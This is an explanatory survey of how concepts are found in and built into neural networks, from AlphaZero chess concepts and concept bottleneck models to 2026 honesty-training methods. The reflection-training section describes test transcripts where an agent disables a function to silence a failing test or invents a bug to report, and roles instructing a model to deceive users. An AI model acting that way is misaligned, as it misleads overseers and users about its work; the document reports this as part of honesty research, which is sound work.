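Some networks cannot describe their concepts in words. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, outputs only moves and evaluations. It learned by playing against itself, so its concepts did not come from people. It also plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that people could usefully learn.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before it chooses a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

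### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already have. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, and the researchers defined another 116. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and their accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million. After that, accuracy increased with layer depth and levelled off around layer 10 of 20.

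They also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from a few of these concepts, which showed when each began to matter.

| Training step | Development |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space begin to affect the evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to have an effect, which grows substantially from 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
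| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, assessed games between versions before he had seen these results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued material better, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. His account agrees well with the measurements.

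AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, though. Nearly all early recorded human games begin with the same move, e4, and players later used a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 possible moves about equally likely and narrowed them down to the equivalent of about seven. The comparison is uneven, because the human records are mostly of strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. Separate training runs also differed from each other. In one famous opening, two runs gave more than 85% probability to one reply and two gave more than 85% to another, although experts consider both replies equally good.

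Human concepts explained AlphaZero's later layers less well. McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring components and could not explain most of those in later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats also became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", but the lower accuracy could also mean that the network has already used the information to choose a move and no longer keeps it.

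### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's plans

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Any concept behind the disagreement was therefore likely one that AlphaZero had learned late.

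For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and a line that it considered worse. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the two lines, they looked for a vector v with

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. They kept v sparse, with most of its entries at zero, so that it would represent as little as possible besides the reason for the plan. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

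Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of (3, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (4, 2, 1) in the worse one. Both (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) meet the condition, since 5 is more than 2 and −3 is more than −4. A second rejected line with activations of (1, 4, 1) rules out (−1, 0, 0), because −3 is less than −1. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branched off at later moves.

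They then kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A *prototype* of a concept is a position in which v favours AlphaZero's chosen line over a worse one at every step. For each concept, the student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. Students improved much more from training on prototypes than from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

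Students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good training material in general, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the specific concept.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each set. The novelty score is

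error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

and a concept passed only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left. But the score measures what is typical of AlphaZero's games, not what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea perfectly well and rarely get to use it. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's own play, which probably gave its directions an advantage.

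### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In one prototype, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moves it back to e3. Provoking a pawn move in this way is a familiar idea. But a few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and continues to develop its pieces. The sacrifice works because the pawn move has weakened the black king's position, and White would be lost without that weakness.

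Another prototype of the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also compared it with labelled concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. A player could not work out from these descriptions when to give up a queen, so the researchers taught the concepts through examples.

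### Four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

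| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The study gives +6 for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 of 16.) If all the puzzles were independent, chance would produce an overall difference this large about 3% of the time, but they are grouped by player and concept, so they are not fully independent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small because the counts for the 13 concepts imply at least 0.32. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

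The cause of the improvement is less clear. Schut and colleagues mention that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They consider this less likely because players this strong look for such moves anyway. But the study had no control group, so its results can't show whether the players learned a concept or learned what kind of answer AlphaZero tends to give. The tests on artificial students did include such a comparison, using random positions.

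Researchers could add a control without recruiting more world champions. Each player could take the first test on six concepts, study the solutions for three of them, and then take the second test on all six. If scores rose as much for the three unstudied concepts as for the three studied ones, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. That would be useful to a chess player, but it would not show that the individual vectors correspond to concepts people can learn.

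### One new word

People learn many concepts from examples and then name them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could similarly learn a new word and explain it. They had argued earlier that human vocabulary is too small for discussing machine concepts.

The researchers added a new token to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only the token's *embedding*, the vector that starts its residual stream. Each training example had a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token, and a response that showed the desired behaviour. Training made these responses more likely relative to the model's usual ones. There were 700 questions for each of seven behaviours, with three responses to each question.

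The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, and they call its answer a *self-verbalization*. Although the model had been shown only the behaviour and no definition, it described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A description like this could be a guess, so they checked it with *plug-in evaluation*. They put the description into the request in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour changed. If b is the model's usual score, t the score of the training examples and x the score with the description, the result is

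(x − b) / (t − b)

For example, answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and those in the training set for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A description that reduced the average to 15.8 would close 27.1 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 65%. The table gives this percentage for the new word, a longer description and the best one-word synonym. To produce the longer description, the researchers asked the model twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised the answers.

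| Behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions did almost as well as the words they described, but a high score does not mean that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers told the model, among other things, to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are certainly wrong, although it suggests a stranger behaviour than giving incorrect answers. The summary may also reflect more than the model's own account. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini detected how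 often the word appeared in the answers, which any outside observer could have done.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of the suggestions was "lack". They thought this was a failure until they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

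Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for such words, which change a model's behaviour in the same way as the new word although people see no connection. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that "lack" described the learned word better than "single-sentence" did, because asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. The model also suggested "record", but that word did not shorten answers. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so the result does not show that "lack" would work on other companies' models.

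Some of the other strange synonyms may have a simpler cause. The researchers started training each new embedding from that of an existing word: "accurate" for the three behaviours that concern length, and "single" for the other four. The synonyms may partly reflect those starting words. For short answers, the model suggested "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For frequent use of "like", it suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The "like" synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap, so plug-in evaluation correctly rejected them as descriptions of the behaviour. "Exact" and "precise" closed 36% and 48%, perhaps because people also expect a precise answer to be short.

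A machine-only synonym is useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't teach a person anything. Plug-in evaluation only tests whether a description works on a model, so researchers should combine it with the earlier test of whether people can recognise a concept from its description alone. "Lack" would probably fail the test with people, while "answers of one terse sentence" might pass both.

People also knew the answer in advance in these experiments, because they had chosen the behaviours. The closest case to a machine's own concept was a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. No ordinary word has this meaning. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when given the trained word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt. It could also combine this word with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers.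 Hewitt acknowledges that nobody knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned, and that doing so may be harder for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

### Inherited concepts

Learning a word for a behaviour that someone else has chosen is different from inventing a concept. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current AI systems search and recombine within a vocabulary that people supplied, and rarely decide for themselves when to expand it. Their example of inventing a concept is a model that has never seen any mathematics, looks at five apples, seven chairs and three people, and comes up with the concept of number and keeps it for later use. They write that no current system does this.

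They also give a formal test for a new concept π. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget, L′(f) the same length once π is available, and L(π) the length of π's definition. The concept has to pay for itself over a whole family of tasks:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

Suppose that π takes 40 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 30 symbols to 20. With ten tasks, the total, including the definition, falls from 300 to 240. With three, it rises from 90 to 100, so the concept is not worth having. The second condition is that π lets the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before.

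The two conditions do not fit together well as written. An unreachable solution counts as infinitely long, so a single one makes the right-hand side infinite. The first condition then holds automatically if π makes every task solvable, and fails if even one task remains unsolved. Comparing lengths only on tasks that the system could already solve would be more informative. The underlying idea, that a concept should help with many tasks, is still good.

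Cao and Yang map existing systems, including AlphaZero, and place none of them in the region of open-ended invention. They treat DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions, as a limited exception, but note that people supply its tasks and its measure of success.

AlphaZero is a difficult case for the claim that models inherit their concepts. People supplied the rules, the format of the board and the goal of winning, but not concepts such as king safety or the value of a rook. It trained on its own games, which changed as it learned. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from it also helped a student network with positions it had not seen, which comes close to meeting the first condition. So a network can form reusable concepts that were not in its data at the start.

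Cao and Yang make a stronger case when they write about autonomy. Repeated correction changed AlphaZero's weights, and its concepts stopped changing when training stopped. It did not notice that its vocabulary was inadequate or set a concept aside for a future purpose. People extracted the concepts, tested them and chose the examples. It is also unclear whether the extracted concepts are new or are new combinations of old ones. The queen sacrifice uses ideas that every strong player knows. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like existing ones, because it has to use existing words.

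Chess also makes it easy to tell whether a concept is worth keeping, since a strong engine can evaluate any move. Cao and Yang note that a biological hypothesis, by contrast, may take months of experiments to test. Suppose a network trained on blood samples groups patients by an unnamed combination of measurements. To turn this combination into a medical category, researchers would have to define it so that a laboratory could measure it without the network, and then show that it predicts illness in new patients at other hospitals. Until then, they could not tell whether the network had found a new disease marker or merely recognised which laboratory had processed the blood.

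### A proof that nobody has read

Machines have recently produced mathematics far beyond what people can easily learn from them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no person has read it through. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof within a day. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

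In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after AlphaGo's surprising move. But Go players knew which move to study, whereas mathematicians do not know which of the proof's 17 million lines contain the important ideas, if any do. Alpöge released no readable paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary.

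In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it, and that the AI proofs of 2026 have not given them that insight. This would mean, oddly, that if someone explained the argument next year, the same lines of code would become part of a proof without any change to them. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the theorem and that people do not yet understand why it holds. Terence Tao also stresses understanding. In a lecture given before the Riemann proof and quoted by McBurnett, he called for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

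The proof's correctness does not settle whether Claude invented new concepts. Lean would accept a correct proof whether it contained a powerful new idea or millions of lines of known techniques, and Buzzard's remark is compatible with either. Cao and Yang, writing before the Riemann proof, observed that AI makes its fastest discoveries where a fixed test can check the answers, as Lean does here. They could count the proof as an extremely successful search using existing concepts, but someone would have to examine its contents to find out whether they were right.

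That examination should be easier than with AlphaZero, whose concepts are vectors that researchers had to find and interpret, whereas any new definition in a Lean proof is written out in terms of earlier ones. Mathematicians could remove the unnecessary parts of a proof, look for definitions that many later steps rely on, and measure how much longer the proof becomes without each one. The best candidates would be definitions that also shorten proofs of other theorems. People would still have to learn to use them, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans. A good test of that learning would be solving new problems without the machine.

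## Building human concepts in through language and instruction

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples. Researchers can also work in the other direction and train networks to use concepts that people already have. Language is an obvious source of these concepts, because a vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier speakers found useful. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) give the example of number words in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* Hardly anyone could invent exact numbers alone, but people easily learn the words for them as part of a language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them uses numbers.

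Experiments also suggest that words help concepts form. People learn a category more easily if it has a name, and adding language to the training of image networks brings their representations much closer to people's. Some neuroscientists object that the brain's language areas stay inactive during tasks that involve numbers. Lupyan and colleagues reply that an ability can depend on language while it develops, even if other brain areas carry it out later. The most direct test in machines would be to systematically compare networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without it would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

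### A layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* has a layer in which each neuron stands for a concept that people chose in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores. The second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone. One version trains both together to minimise

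label error + λ · (sum of concept errors)

where λ sets how closely the scores must match the concept labels that people supplied. Another trains the two functions separately and gives f the true concepts during training.

A person can correct such a model one concept at a time. Suppose that f grades arthritis in a knee from 0 to 3 as

0.5 + 1.5 · (bone spur) + 1 · (narrow joint space)

For one X-ray, g scores bone spur at 0.9 and narrow joint space at 0.2, so the grade is 2.05. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, and the grade drops to 0.7. In an ordinary network, the radiologist could train a probe for bone spurs but would not know how to change that concept without changing others.

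Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays, using ten medical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did reduce it somewhat on the birds. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections by inserting the recorded concept labels, with no radiologist involved, so the result shows what error-free corrections would achieve.

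One X-ray model performed slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its λ was only 0.01, so training only weakly penalized scores that didn't match their named concepts, and f had learned to rely on other information in those scores.

### What else the scores contain

Researchers call this extra information *leakage*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an extreme case. A model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", and the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, so they carry no information about the answer. But g could give "4" a score of 0.02 for even digits and 0.04 for odd ones. Anyone checking the scores would correctly read both as "not a 4", while f could use the difference to get every answer right.

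One measure of leakage compares a score with the true concept it stands for:

max[0, I(score; label) − I(concept; label)] / H(label)

I is mutual information, as before, and H(label) is the number of bits needed to identify the label. If odd and even digits are equally common, H(label) is 1 bit. The true concept provides 0 bits about the label and the score provides 1, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

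A small λ makes leakage more likely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives an example with two concepts and a label that is true if either concept is. At λ = 1, the score for the first concept varied somewhat with the second concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, it strongly predicted both.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with continuous scores were highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. Rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing.

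Rounding can also make a model useless. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared "hard" bottlenecks, which use yes-or-no concepts, with "soft" ones on three collections of photographs.

| Photographs | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

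PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. A classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models scored about 60 percentage points higher, and that difference has to come from leakage. Their accuracy at recognising the concepts was at least 98%, so that measure alone would not reveal the problem.

The average leakage score can be low even when the problem is this large. If the 158 classes were equally common, identifying one would take 7.3 bits. Forty concept scores that each leaked 0.15 bits could together supply up to 6 bits, yet each would have a leakage of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports averages of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and 0.10 and 0.11 for two designs that represent concepts in richer ways. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts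 the label from the image without using its concepts. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the model also relies on its concepts.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept a task requires. The model should use the named concepts properly and take only the missing information from its other activations. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the label error when every named concept is set to its true value. Training reduces this term most easily by making f rely on the named concepts for the information they contain and on the other activations for the rest.

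The main experiment used images of birds and only 22 named concepts. One model used those concepts alone, while another also used 500 unnamed activations.

| Measure | Named concepts only | With 500 unnamed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Ranking of concept scores (1 is perfect) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The larger model also became more accurate when it received corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted activations for each species matched those of the smaller model, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the smaller model. Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.0, and several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections.

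These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents correction, but they do not show what the 500 unnamed activations represent. Some could respond to the branch a bird sits on. Comparing the five largest weights would not reveal the combined effect of hundreds of small ones. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. They are, but people often choose a bottleneck to learn what a prediction is based on. In this model, f only adds up weighted activations, so the model could output with each answer the share of the winning score that came from named concepts. A doctor might trust a diagnosis if 90% of its score came from "bone spur" but question it if 90% came from unnamed activations.

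### Concepts that a language model proposes

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs is expensive. *Label-free* bottlenecks avoid this by using a language model to list attributes that distinguish the classes, such as "webbed feet" or "a long neck". A model trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, then scores each image against each phrase, and a simple classifier predicts the label from the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. They also need concepts that people can put into words and an image model that already covers the subject, which is a problem in specialised fields.

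Leakage is a particular risk here because nobody has checked the scores against true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that a well-known label-free design leaked strongly because its classifier picked up class information from the exact values of the scores.

The names of the concepts may not matter. Suppose an image's embedding is (3, 1). One concept scores it by adding the two numbers, which gives 4, and another by subtracting the second from the first, which gives 2. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the whole embedding can be recovered from the scores. This is true whether the concepts are called "webbed feet" and "long neck" or anything else. With an embedding of 512 numbers, scores along 512 random directions would almost certainly also be enough to recover it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this result,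 that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the embedding, then enough random concepts preserve that separation with high probability.

Its remedy is to arrange the concepts in a tree. The model might first decide between birds and mammals and then between kinds of bird, using a small set of concepts for each decision. With m decisions, it would take about m times as many random concepts to work equally well, so a small set works only if its concepts are relevant to the decision. The proof also suggests a control for any label-free model, which is to replace its concepts with the same number of random directions and retrain the classifier. If accuracy stays the same, the named concepts do not explain it.

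### Learning from descriptions

Language can guide training without being a required step in every prediction. In *Learning with Latent Language* (2018), Andreas, Klein and Levine first trained a model to carry out tasks from written descriptions. For a new task, the model received only a few examples. It generated candidate descriptions, kept the one that worked best on the examples, and used it for new inputs. A description such as "a red shape above a square" leaves out most details of the pictures, which makes it hard for the model to rely on an accidental one. The method did better than comparable models without descriptions at classifying images, editing text and navigating a simple game. However, it can only choose rules that it can describe, so if the examples depend on something its training descriptions never covered, it will choose the nearest description available.

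*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar et al., 2022) describes agents that learned to solve puzzles while also predicting a representation of a person's description of each puzzle. These agents behaved more like people than agents trained with automatically generated descriptions did. Both groups received text, so the benefit seems to come from the abstractions people use. For example, a person might write "a diagonal line" where a program would list the squares. The same method would presumably pass on people's unhelpful habits as well.

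A third approach learns the meaning of each word separately, by training one small classifier per word. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (Kennington and Schlangen, 2025) reviews this method. If someone calls an object "the red box", its visual features become a positive example for "the", "red" and "box". Objects that nobody described with a given word become negative examples for that word. A robot that learned this way often picked up a word from a single use, with several camera frames of the object.

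The method finds the object that a phrase refers to by multiplying the probabilities for the phrase's words. This works for "red box" but can fail when one word changes what another means. For example, given the phrase "the small elephant", the method could select a grey toy mouse over a young elephant because the mouse is smaller.

| Object | "small" | "elephant" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young elephant | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
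| Toy mouse | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

The method picks the mouse because its classifier for "small" cannot take into account that the speaker meant small for an elephant. Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge that combining words is a weakness and suggest linking the classifiers to formal grammars and language models.

Instructions can also determine what a robot ignores. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Peng and colleagues had a user describe a task, such as bringing a piece of fruit. A language model then chose which features of the scene mattered and hid the rest. The robot learned from a few demonstrations in this simplified scene. If the fruit always lay beside a blue cup in the demonstrations, hiding the cup kept the robot from learning to look for it. In simulated tasks, the simplified scenes resembled hand-designed ones, took far less time to make, and helped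 robots cope with misleading correlations. However, the method depends on the language model choosing the right features. If it hides a pan of hot oil because the request mentioned only fruit, more demonstrations will not help the robot avoid the pan.

### The odd one out

People can also convey concepts by making comparisons. In a common task, they look at three pictures and pick the odd one out. Their choice indicates which two seem most alike to them, and they don't have to explain why.

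If s_ab is the similarity between a network's activations for pictures a and b, the network's probability of choosing c as the odd one out is

e^(s_ab) / (e^(s_ab) + e^(s_ac) + e^(s_bc))

Suppose the pictures show a green gecko, a salmon and a leaf, and the network's similarity scores mostly reflect colour, with 2 for gecko and leaf, 1 for gecko and salmon, and 0 for salmon and leaf. The network picks the salmon as the odd one out with 67% probability and the leaf with 24%. If people pick the leaf, training moves the gecko closer to the salmon and away from the leaf.

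Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used such judgements on a larger scale in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They had noticed that image networks capture fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as between living and man-made things. The researchers trained a teacher network to reproduce people's choices, used it to generate judgements about many more images, and retrained several large image models on those judgements. The retrained models matched people's choices and uncertainty more closely. They also did better on a range of standard tasks and on unusual images, which suggests that they had learned something useful beyond how to imitate people's answers.

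Similarity judgements are ambiguous too, because the choice of the leaf fits *animal*, *has eyes* and *can move* equally well. They also depend on the person's purpose. A cook might group the salmon with an edible leaf, and a radiologist needs to distinguish two shadows that most people would call identical. Training on the average person's judgements could blur distinctions that matter to an expert, so it makes sense to test retrained models on expert tasks as well as everyday ones.

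### Training what a model would say

Two methods from 2026 act on a language model's internal states. The first follows from the finding that much of a model's unspoken reasoning uses directions linked to words it could say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should change how it handles the situation, even when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this idea with *counterfactual reflection training* on Claude Haiku 4.5:

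1. The researchers collected partly finished tasks from 10,000 prompts and stopped each at a random point. In one, the model had disabled a function to silence a failing test.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The original model wrote an answer with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.
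4. They removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. The loss covered only this answer, so the model never saw a better way to do the task itself.

Neither test prompted the model to reflect. In one, the researchers placed the model in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one to report, then asked for a progress summary. In the other, they gave it 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then ablated directions for words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active after training.

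| Test | Original model | After training | Original, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, ablation undid nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, so the new word-linked states seem to have made the model more honest. The second result is less clear because ablation made the trained model worse by 0.18 but also made the original model worse by 0.10, so part of the effect is unrelated to the new training.

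Both tests contain only situations where something is wrong, so a model that confessed to misconduct every time would get a perfect score. A fair test would include transcripts in which the agent found a real bug, to check whether the trained model still reports it with confidence. The method also assumes that the model's reflections are good. The model wrote them itself, so a principle it misunderstands would become part of its training.

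### Keeping a concept readable

The second method makes chosen information easy to read from a model's activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, developed it because a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score is a poor check on individual claims in its descriptions. In an audit of one released autoencoder, only about 2% of specific claims clearly affected the reconstruction when changed, which Dingeto considers a lower bound.

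Dingeto's alternative is *decodability supervision*. Simple linear readers train alongside the language model and try to recover chosen facts from one of its layers. The combined loss is

L_LM + w · L_readers

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token and w sets the weight of the readers' errors. The language model's own weights change to reduce both, so it learns to keep the facts where a linear reader can find them. New probes, trained afterwards, then check the result independently.

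In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the facts were whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text. New probes ranked texts containing a word above texts without it 97–99% of the time, compared with 77–80% in a model trained without the readers. Prediction error did not detectably increase with 64 words, but with 512 words it rose enough to lower the probability of the correct next token by about 13–18% on average.

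The readable facts could also be used to check descriptions. In one test, an attacker replaced a true word in a description with a false one, using the change that worsened the reconstruction score least. A probe on the supervised model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The supervised model had this advantage only for the chosen words.

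An early version with 512 words failed. Most of the words are absent from any given text, so the readers reduced their loss by always predicting "absent". The problem was only discovered when new, independent probes could recover nothing. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word is present solved it.

As with any probe, accurate readings show what a model stores but not what it uses. Dingeto found that interfering with the activations at the supervised layer barely changed the model's behaviour. The ablation results for reflection training are better evidence of use, but they cover broad groups of words, and nobody has checked individual claims this way.

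### What a word leaves open

All of these methods assume that people and machines mean the same thing by the same words. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI system adds bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request. If the person then asks for something "less childish", the system may change the colours and keep the crowded layout.

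Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system state its interpretation before it acts, including which attributes are relevant, what values they have and which matter most. The user could then add "amount of text" to the list or put legibility first. They illustrate this framework with examples, but its benefits remain untested. In tests of the nearest equivalent, correcting concept bottlenecks, a program supplied the right answers. Real users may not notice which concept is wrong, and they make mistakes of their own. Combining descriptions with examples, as Andreas and colleagues did, is a more thoroughly tested way to narrow down a meaning, because each rules out interpretations that the other allows.

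Whether named concepts reduce accuracy depends on which concepts are chosen. In the X-ray study, doctors define the arthritis grade largely by the ten concepts used, and the bottleneck matched an ordinary network trained on about four times as much data. PartImageNet's 40 parts barely describe its classes, and a strict bottleneck failed on it. Before building a bottleneck, researchers can train a classifier to predict the class from the true concept labels alone. If it reaches only 12% accuracy, they need better concepts or an unnamed remainder like Espinosa Zarlenga's.

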